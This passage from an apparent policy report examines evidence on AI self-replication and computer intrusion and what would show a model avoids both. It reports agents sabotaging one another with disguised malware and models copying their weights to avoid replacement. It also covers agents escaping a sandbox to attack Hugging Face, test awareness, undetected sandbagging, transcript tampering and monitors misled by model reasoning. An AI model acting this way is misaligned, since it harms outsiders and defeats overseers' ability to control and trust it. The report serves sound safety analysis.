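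Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and the other eight models took it in about 2% of their runs. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Two of the eight versions allowed the shortcut, so the 5.1% is not exactly a rate of rule-breaking. None of the tasks gave a model the chance to copy itself, and the unassigned account is the closest any of them came to a break-in.

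### Agents that attacked one another

An experiment in August 2026 produced much more aggressive behaviour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told each copy to rewrite the same server software, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. The researchers did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

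The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed it was deliberate. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage the others, using what Anthropic calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

Anthropic published figures on how the conflicts ended, but not the share of runs in which agents used malware. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all. Agents running Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

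Mythos agents often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a hidden background program. In several runs Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language was fastest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them.

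The malware was a program the agents had written, not a copy of the model, so the agents did not replicate themselves. If someone had switched off the three agents, their scripts might have kept running, but no model would have remained to adapt them.

Most of the sabotage wasn't intrusion under the working definition either. At least some agents had full administrator rights on the shared machine, so an agent that locked out a rival was abusing access it already had. Some of the first moves may have been reasonable, since an engineer who sees an unknown account deleting files might well block it. That doesn't explain the disguises, which the agents planned to mislead the others. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary coding job can lead models to use an attacker's methods, and weaker evidence that they would break into a stranger's computer. Rerunning it with agents that know about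 one another from the start would help show how much of the aggression came from the misunderstanding.

### Copying a service to keep it running

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested only self-replication. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory put each agent in charge of an online service running on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. The agent was itself one instance of that service. The first scenario was the load-balancing test that also appears in the laboratory's risk report. The second was the harsher version of that test, in which an automatic process kept shrinking the service. The instructions did not mention copying. The researchers tested 21 model variants, ten times in each scenario.

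They reported that over 50% of the agents showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication", meaning that they made more copies than the task needed. In the first scenario, 14 of the 21 variants did this at least once, and in the second 11 did. Air and colleagues later summarised the result as over half of the models attempting to replicate, but 18 variants made at least one copy in each scenario.

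The number of excess copies varied widely. In the first scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 added exactly two copies in every trial, which was enough, while Qwen-2.5-72B added 6.6 on average. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 added 6.3 on average and added more than it needed in nine of ten trials.

Most of this copying was probably authorised. The agents had direct control of the cluster and orders to take "appropriate measures", and adding instances is the standard remedy for an overloaded service. The researchers also expected copying. They wrote that in the first scenario the "agent should replicate" under heavy load, and in the second they counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a new, separate deployment. The agents had no stated limit on the number of copies, so those that made too many were wasteful but did not break a rule. Ordinary scaling software can also create too many copies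 if a setting is badly chosen.

The second scenario is more doubtful because the agent was working against a process that the cluster's operator had presumably set up on purpose. A careful administrator would have asked which of the two instructions mattered more. But the agent had been told to keep the service running "despite these ongoing reductions", so it arguably had permission.

Zhang and colleagues' smaller follow-up, which repeated the first scenario with four models, is better evidence. They told the agent it was not permitted to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. In another version, they also warned the agent that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. The table shows how many of ten trials produced a copy.

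| Model | No ban | Ban on using resources | Ban and threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their own figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial. They also concluded that the threat of shutdown can bring the risk back, citing o4-mini. Under that threat, o4-mini made copies in only one more trial out of ten, which could easily be chance.

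Three of the four models made copies despite being told not to. The instructions still conflicted, as the researchers intended, because the agent had to restore a service but was forbidden to give it more resources. The right response was to report the conflict. An agent that follows whichever order it prefers is a problem for any red line, but this falls short of a model copying itself to escape control.

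The copies made by closed models also fall outside the working definition, because those agents copied only their software and settings, not the weights. All 21 variants are now old. The February 2026 edition of the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests newer models for other risks, but it covers the second scenario again with the same variants.

### Copying to avoid being replaced

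The best-known early result on unprompted copying comes from *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (2024), a paper by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy what they took to be their weights to another server when they learned they would be replaced. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class the tests as "strongly nudged" and as evidence of capability, because the tests showed that models could act this way but not how often they would. Others often cite the result as a sign that models want to survive.

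Later results support that reading. In its May 2025 system card, a safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguished between starting an escape and continuing one. The model made unauthorised copies of its supposed weights in only a few instances, generally when it was about to be retrained in a clearly harmful way and an outside group was ready to look after the copy safely. In the published example, the model discovered that it would be trained to work for Wagner, the Russian mercenary company. Anthropic conceded that this scenario stretched "the limits of plausibility".

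However, once Opus 4 believed that it had already escaped, it generally carried on. In one test, researchers told the model that it was running on a rented server without Anthropic's authorisation, and gave it notes that appeared to be from an earlier copy of itself. It followed the notes without questioning what it was doing. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference, in which the model treated the earlier copy as it would a user. Anthropic found that ordinary training did little to discourage the behaviour and added specific measures only late, so the released model still largely behaved this way.

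This matters for self-replication because a chain of copies has to be started only once, which could be done by a criminal or happen through one rare failure among millions of sessions. Each new copy would then be in the situation where Opus 4 tended to go along. A low rate of models starting to copy themselves is therefore less reassuring than it looks unless the copies also tend to stop.

Apollo also tested an early version of Opus 4 and saw it attempt to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice, but advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to a fault that made the version too obedient to harmful instructions. It did not have the same tests run on the final model, but concluded from similar tests of its own that the problem had largely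 gone.

There is little evidence on whether models released since then copy themselves unprompted. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a study by Hopman and colleagues that looked for self-preservation and resource gathering in realistic settings. The rates were low, but rose sharply when the researchers added text encouraging the model to act on its own initiative. None of the investigations of the 2026 intrusions reported a model copying its weights. These results suggest that spontaneous self-replication is rare, though few experiments have given a recent model both access to its weights and somewhere to send them.

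### Contrived scenarios, role-play and wording

Critics can fairly object that many of these scenarios are contrived. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) offered models a safe tool and a harmful one in thousands of simulated tasks, some about hacking and self-proliferation. The researchers warned the models not to use the harmful tool, then made the safe one return an error every time and increased the pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases, but few workplaces would offer a dangerous tool alongside a safe one that always fails.

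Zhang and colleagues answer this kind of objection by comparing their work to a crash test, which is also simplified and still useful. The comparison is reasonable, but a crash test doesn't measure how often people crash. Similarly, these experiments are better at identifying what triggers bad behaviour than at estimating how common it is.

The experiments agree closely that models are more likely to act unsafely when the permitted route is blocked. Blocking it had the largest effect in *Instrumental Choices*. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents behave when a task becomes risky, compared scenarios with and without a safe way forward. In one of its comparisons, all four models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way, by 16 to 60 percentage points. The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, since many of the agents' tasks may have been impossible.

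A model may also be acting out a role. Its training data includes many stories about machines that escape, and a prompt about its imminent replacement resembles the opening of such a story. Anthropic found a clear case in early versions of Opus 4, which sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from published research transcripts that had ended up in the training data.

A model that acts out an escape with real tools can really escape, so role-play matters less for safety than for prediction. If the behaviour needs a dramatic cue, it will be rare in offices that never provide one. Tests can also understate the behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The best remedy is to set an ordinary task, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did. The basic version of their task did not mention survival or replacement, and it produced a much lower rate than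 the dramatic scenarios.

The most damaging objection is that the rates depend on wording. In *PropensityBench*, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names without changing their descriptions or warnings. Earlier experiments on whether models resist being shut down reported high rates of sabotage, but a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. *History Anchors* (2026) reports the largest change. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read a record of three harmful steps and then chose the next one. They chose a harmful action in none of 100 scenarios, but in 91% to 98% after the researchers added one sentence asking for consistency with the earlier steps.

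That sentence comes close to an instruction to do harm, so the result is better evidence of obedience than of spontaneous behaviour. Some changes of wording have less effect. When *AURA-Eval* removed the requirement that a model write down its thoughts before acting, unsafe behaviour rose by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points, but the leading models remained much safer than the open-weight ones. Comparisons between models, or between two versions of a task, are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

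A developer can't dismiss a high rate because it took an unusual prompt. Once a model is on sale, users write the prompts, and some will ask it to be consistent, take initiative or succeed no matter what, without expecting an attack. The useful figure for a regulator is the highest rate across the wordings customers are likely to use, which a developer can find only by testing many of them.

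## What would show that a model will not do either

Russell's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model stays off the market if its developer can't show that it is safe. "If that's not possible, so be it," Russell told the Senate in 2023. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, a company could sell a model that nobody had examined. The developer can also investigate most easily, because it holds the weights, training records and transcripts.

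*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* adds that policymakers and regulators must define the line before developers have to prove compliance. They would do so by working through cases until little doubt remains about what is acceptable and what isn't. This order is fair, because nobody can prove compliance with a rule against intrusion before knowing whose permission counts.

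### The comparison with nuclear power

Russell took his standard of proof from nuclear regulation. In the paper that *Red Lines* reproduces, he explains that nuclear rules define "core uncovery", when cooling water no longer covers the fuel, and "core damage". Operators must show that the expected time before either event exceeds a set minimum. They do this with a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent failures if the accident needs all of them at once, and roughly adds them if any one would be enough.

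Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor core overheats only if two pumps fail in the same year, and that each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000 a year. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that stops both, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. A regulator can therefore overturn the result by questioning the independence, as in Russell's example of the two tubes, even if the arithmetic is correct. Similarly, Russell notes that a medical trial on a random sample of adults gives error bounds for adults, and a regulator can question whether they hold for children.

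A developer could draw a fault tree for a break-in by a sandboxed agent, in which the model has to try, the sandbox has to fail, and the monitor has to miss the attempt. If each has a 1% chance, multiplying them gives one in a million, but the failures may share a cause. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the attack in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same bad reasoning contributed to the attack and weakened a check on it, so a regulator should not let the developer multiply the probability that the model tries by the probability that the monitor misses it.

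The blogger who reproduced Russell's paper objected that fault trees suit only simple physical cases. The main difficulty is assigning the probabilities at the bottom of the tree rather than defining the line, since an unauthorised login is about as definite an event as a damaged reactor core. Engineers have records of how often pumps fail, but nobody has a comparable record for a new model. People also deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the OECD article points out that such failures are not random errors.

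### Formal proof

The World Economic Forum contributors call formal proof the "gold standard" for software. A formal proof shows, in steps a computer can check, that a program meets an exact specification for every possible input, whereas testing can only sample the inputs. Russell wanted developers to prove that no sequence of inputs would make a system behave unacceptably, or to find one that would.

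For self-replication, the most practical proof would concern the software around the model. A developer could try to prove that the program guarding the weights never releases them without the right key, which would not require understanding the model. The proof would assume that the hardware works as specified and that staff protect the keys, and a regulator could check both. It would not rule out an employee physically removing the weights.

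Intrusion is harder to rule out by proof, because permission depends on the target's owner, not on the program. A developer might prove that an agent can connect only to approved machines, but the agent could still attack one of those. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service they were allowed to use, so they would still have got out even if a correct proof had shown that the sandbox permitted no other connection.

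A proof about the model's own behaviour would be far more ambitious. Russell told the Senate that the internal workings of large language models were largely impossible to understand, and nobody has published a proof that such a model will never attempt a break-in. It is not entirely clear whether he would accept anything less than proof. He asked for "either statistical evidence or mathematical proof that can be inspected" in an interview with Fichou (2025), *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*, but said in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that formal mathematical guarantees were needed. Language models could still reach the market under the first standard, but not, for now, under the second.

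A computer can check the steps of such a proof, however many there are. The regulator's job is to judge whether the specification and the assumptions match the real world. This answers the blogger, who doubted that regulators could use such proofs because they would be unable to follow them after a dozen pages.

### Safety cases and the part that judgement plays

A developer who can't prove that a model is safe can still argue that it is. The World Economic Forum contributors suggest that regulators require a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Because a safety case is specific to an environment, one written for a model in a chat window doesn't cover the same model with a harness and an internet connection.

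Anthropic's risk reports are a published example of this kind of argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot version, and the company published Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in February, mainly about Claude Opus 4.6. One of the dangers it covers is that a model takes its own weights out of the company and operates by itself. The assessment of the model has four parts:

- what earlier models and the training process gave Anthropic reason to expect
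- what tests of the model's goals and behaviour found
- whether the model could have undermined those tests
- how well it could reason without leaving a visible trace, and carry out long tasks

Anthropic then considered its monitoring and security, and rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Readers can see what this rating depends on most. For example, the good test results would be weak evidence if the model could have deceived its testers.

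The rating is a judgement, not a calculated probability. Anthropic wrote that it did "not believe" the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. It also judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. METR also reviewed a separate report on sabotage, and found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

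Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents. Anthropic's new report splits the risk into the chance that a model is misaligned, the harm that would follow, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it helps only if someone can measure the terms.

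Much of the August argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence that the company would notice. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model planning serious harm would have to think about it so often that Anthropic would catch it at least once. He replied that Anthropic noticed its own models' attacks on outsiders only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. A letter from US congressman Greg Casar's office makes the same criticism, which is strong because the argument relies on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour. Mowshowitz was also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from taking its own weights.

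A well-reasoned safety case still fails if one of its premises is false. The February report listed filters against weapons advice among the company's protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been off for those contractor chats for eleven months. A safety case for a sandbox could fail the same way if nobody checked that the sandbox was closed.

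Anthropic's risk report estimated the chance of a catastrophe, whereas a ban on self-replication or intrusion applies to the act, however little harm it does. In its *Progress Report* (2026) on a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. That finding could be consistent with a low risk of catastrophe, but a rogue deployment would break the ban on self-replication if it included an unauthorised copy on another machine.

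### What a clean test record allows

Repeated testing gives a number, which a safety case often lacks. Suppose a model violates a red line with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

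The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is about 3 violations per 10,000 sessions. If customers start a million sessions a day, that limit allows up to about 300 violations a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | Violations allowed at a million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
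| 100 | About 3 in 100 | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | About 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 1.1 billion | About 3 in 1.1 billion | 1 a year |

The last row requires far more trials than ordinary testing involves, and more than twice the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its incidents.

A regulator also has to see the failed tests. A model that violates the rule an average of 3 times in 10,000 trials has about a 5% chance of passing a 10,000-trial test with no violations. If a developer tests 14 equally unsafe versions, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. If the developer reports only the passing test, the 95% confidence level is meaningless.

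The number of trials can also be misleading. A developer might reach 10,000 by running 100 tasks 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the repeats add very little. The developer has effectively tested 100 cases, so the upper limit is about 3% of tasks.

### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The calculation holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of real use, and customers will bring tasks that no tester thought of. Russell told the Senate that his group had studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, and found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style. Thousands of ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness. He also cited research showing that someone can hide an undetectable backdoor in a trained network, so that a specially made input produces whatever output they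 want.

Mythos 5's behaviour in tests depended heavily on the task. It did severe harm in about 80% of runs when Anthropic simulated its own incident, but Anthropic never saw it attack in a simplified replay of the attack on Hugging Face. A developer who ran only the replay would have seen no attacks. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious, because the company had never tested an impossible hacking task with mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

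Those checks also failed to distinguish a better version from a worse one. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for respecting limits. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic later concluded that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that had probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

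Agents can also influence one another, so violations may come in bursts. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after one of them found a way in. Testing agents one at a time would miss this, however many trials the developer ran. An average of one violation a day could mean one every day, or none for almost two years and then 700 in an afternoon, which would be much harder to contain.

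Clean trials are also weaker evidence if a model has test awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 clean trials, only 1,000 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper limit rises from 300 violations a day to 3,000. If it recognises every test, the trials set no upper limit. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, a sign that it adjusts to its audience.

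Mowshowitz argues that test awareness makes test results least reliable when a model is dangerously misaligned. This is right, because such a model benefits most from behaving well in tests, so its results could look the same as a harmless model's.

The rate of about 80% could also overstate the danger, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and the model correctly concluded that the situation was fake. But Mythos 5 had also concluded that its situation was fake while it was attacking real systems, so a developer can't simply discount harmful acts in a simulation.

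### When testing causes the violation

A regulator who demands more trials also creates more opportunities for a test to go wrong. Suppose a developer runs a million trials, the model tries to attack an outsider in 1% of them, and one attempt in 10,000 gets through a fault in the sandbox. The expected number of real intrusions is one. Intrusions may happen in clusters, because a wrong network setting affects every run that shares it, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

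More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they are also riskier, because a model that can't tell a test from real life may not notice when a test has become real. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this problem. Many training exercises take place in simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was fake. In one training exercise, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox.

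A regulator that requires hacking tests should first require proof that the tests are cut off from the internet, and an automatic stop if a model gets out. Otherwise the approval process could cause the break-ins that the rule forbids.

### Whether language models can meet the standard

Russell argues that language models cannot be shown to comply, partly because of how developers try to make them safe. Training on human feedback makes bad answers rarer, but he thinks it supports no high-confidence statement about what the model will do. Attempts to provoke violations can show at most that violations are difficult to provoke, and people keep finding new ways round the safeguards. The OECD article considers whether developers can prove compliance and concludes that "probably they cannot." It adds that a better understanding of these models might make matters worse for developers by showing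 that the models would cross the line, since they learn by imitating people, who do not always behave safely.

Those who accept this reasoning conclude that developers should return to the design stage. According to the OECD article, the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on what developers can currently achieve.

Others would accept a small risk if other safeguards back up the model. Anthropic expects any single layer of protection to fail sometimes, and the World Economic Forum contributors also want built-in safeguards in case the safety case fails. *Red Lines*, written by a blogger, goes further, arguing that engineers made aircraft fly first and made them safe only later, after many pilots had died. That is a poor precedent for self-replication, because an airline can ground a faulty aircraft, but it may be impossible to recall a copy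 running on a stranger's machine.

The nuclear comparison gives some support to those who accept a bounded risk, because an operator has to show that core damage is rare, not impossible. The disagreement is about whether anyone can establish such a bound for a language model. Nobody has done so for intrusion by an agent with hacking skills and open internet access. The 3/*n* limit depends on assumptions that the 2026 incidents contradicted, and the published risk reports rely on judgement at the most important steps. A regulator applying Russell's standard would have to refuse such an agent or restrict what it can reach.

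The developer of a closed model can argue that the model won't self-replicate because its weights are secure, instead of relying on the model's good behaviour. The developer of an open-weight model can't make that argument, and would have to show that the model can't or won't copy itself, on any machine and however strangers retrain it.

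## Preventing and stopping both in deployed systems

Nobody can yet prove that a capable language model will never copy itself or break into another computer, so safeguards have to work when the model tries. Four groups can apply them: the developer that trains the model, the operator that runs it as an agent, the companies that supply computing power, and the owners of the computers it might attack. OpenAI was both developer and operator of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its published response gives figures for several safeguards, but OpenAI calculated nearly all of these figures itself after the attack, and METR did not check them.

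### The developer

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful orders, such as a user's request to break into a computer. The developer can also train it to stop when a task is impossible, because an agent given an innocent task might otherwise break into another computer to finish it.

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes taught the opposite. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI says more of its training now also scores how an agent does a task. Models earn rewards for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

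Early results are good but uneven. In a test modelled on the July incident, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The gain on ordinary work was smaller. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have learned to avoid the fault OpenAI was looking for without improving as much elsewhere.

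The developer of a closed model can also secure its weights, which stops the model from copying itself but not from breaking into other computers or installing someone else's model. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) describes tests in which models struggled to get weights past the more realistic defences. This result now offers little reassurance, because models have since become much better at breaking into networks. The agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster in July 2026 also obtained logins for the service that stores the company's secrets. Developers should therefore protect weights with barriers that still work when an agent controls the surrounding machines.

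### The operator

An operator can stop an agent from attacking outside machines or copying itself to them by running it in a sandbox with no internet access, provided the sandbox has no overlooked way out. OpenAI had tested the sandbox it used in July, but the agents still got out through previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI therefore designed its new research network on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. Risky code must run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It may not reach the internet, even indirectly, but it can get stored web content from a restricted service. OpenAI also removed a login that many agents had shared. In August the company was still building parts of this design, so the case for it rested on sound engineering principles, not yet on test results. OpenAI plans to use its own models to attack the barriers regularly, which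 would provide better evidence.

Most deployed agents couldn't work in such isolation. An agent that books travel, for example, has to reach airlines' websites. Operators can still limit which sites an agent can reach and which logins it holds. An agent that only needs to read a calendar can do less damage with a read-only login. These limits don't prevent an agent from attacking a site it is allowed to visit.

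#### Instructions and a second opinion

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computers outside its task. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products. The agents in July had run with much simpler instructions.

The result is plausible, because Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after hints that it had no authorisation. But the figure is less precise than it sounds, because OpenAI called the experiments preliminary, did not publish the rates behind the ratio, and credited ChatGPT's harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The wording "can drop" also suggests that the figure is a favourable case rather than an average.

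A hundredfold drop may not be enough when many agents run at once. If it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the other test from 48% to 0.48%, about 6 of 1,200 agents would still overstep, and it took only one to cause the incident at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also offers "auto-review", in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions before the agent carries it out. The reviewer can block the action or ask the user. OpenAI tested it on records from July and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The rest would have gone ahead unless the agent had already stopped. Auto-review is useful because it can prevent damage, but it depends on the reviewer's judgement and on the system recognising which actions need extra permissions.

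#### Monitoring

A monitor watches an agent while it works and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. OpenAI's monitors are models that check other models' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around security. OpenAI was not running them on the July tests. It calculated that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

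This estimate may be too favourable, because during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A monitor that recognises the last incident may miss a different one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alarm in June. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* went further, stating that the company believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, but the published results are better evidence that OpenAI would have detected the attack than that it would have stopped it.

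Monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors read. Either way, an operator is safer with a second record of what the machine did, kept where the agent can't change it.

A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reveal what it intends. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its report on GPT-6 Astra that if the model secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The company regards the model's training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also calls for ways of checking models that don't rely on their written reasoning.

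Few other companies monitor agents as closely. Forkast cited a 2026 survey of 750 senior technology leaders by the software company Gravitee, in which 90% of organisations used agents that nobody monitored. Gravitee sells tools for managing agents, so it benefits from a high figure, but even if the true rate were half that, 45% of organisations would have unmonitored agents.

#### The 30-minute rule

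For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have another 30 minutes to decide, so an agent could have up to an hour to act. That would have been quick enough for the attack on Hugging Face, given more than a day's warning, but it may be too slow for self-replication, since each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. A block on unapproved transfers of weights would work faster because it needs no human decision. Automatic shutdown, which the World Economic Forum contributors also favoured, is OpenAI's eventual goal for severe cases.

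False alarms make automatic shutdown disruptive. As an invented example, suppose customers start a million sessions a day and 10 involve a real violation. A monitor that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions would raise about 1,010 alarms, only about 10 of them real. Stopping every flagged session would interrupt 1,000 harmless jobs a day. If people spent 30 minutes reviewing each alarm, they would need about 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time staff. OpenAI therefore applies the rule only to the most severe alerts, so a real violation that the monitor rates as less severe gets a slower response.

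Stopping a large experiment is also expensive. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company halted some training after the incident, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August. A responder who expects to be blamed for such a delay may hesitate, so OpenAI is also specifying who can stop an activity and who can approve restarting it.

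### Computing providers

An AI system needs an account and a way to pay to run copies of itself on rented servers. The rental company can check customers' identities, watch for unusual use and respond to reports of abuse. If it finds a copy, it is one of the few outsiders able to stop it at once, because it can switch off the server without the renter's cooperation.

The evidence that identity checks keep AI systems out dates from 2025 and is too old to rely on in December 2026. In *RepliBench*, models could handle payments but completely failed a simulated identity check. Even then, the AI Security Institute expected newer models to do much better because image-generation tools were improving.

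Identity checks at sign-up also don't help when an agent uses an existing customer's account. In July OpenAI's agents found a publicly exposed login for one company's storage service and used the account for several days to hold files and stolen credentials. Providers can reduce this risk by searching for exposed logins and cancelling them.

On 20 July OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had also come across that account in its own investigation, which helped confirm that both companies were looking at the same attack. A provider that keeps good records and answers reports quickly can therefore help investigators identify a system sooner, even if it fails to keep the system out.

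Providers can do little about copies on hijacked computers, because there is no rental contract to cancel.

### The owners of possible targets

The last group of safeguards works whichever model is attacking and whether or not a person sent it. Computer owners can fix known flaws, limit what each account can do, and watch for intruders. Fixing known flaws, including most of those in Palisade's easy targets, protects well against an agent that relies on them, but not against one that finds new flaws, as OpenAI's agent did.

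Limiting each account's permissions can contain an intruder that has already got in. One of the most damaging steps at Hugging Face involved a shared account that had administrator rights over several groups of machines because of an old configuration error, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Correcting the error beforehand would have taken little effort and might have kept the attack much smaller.

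The attack was hard to detect because the agents tried so many things. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. noze adds that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face's systems did not rate them as serious enough or connect them in time. An AI-assisted system eventually connected them. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

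A developer's safeguards can hinder defenders. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to show a model large amounts of the attackers' code. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would normally take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that this part of the disclosure drew more attention than the attack itself.

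Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on closed models. One remedy is to verify defenders' identities and give them wider access. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to give its model's most advanced security abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders would have to arrange access before an attack, because verifying a company's identity could take longer than the attack itself.

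### What remains when anyone can download the weights

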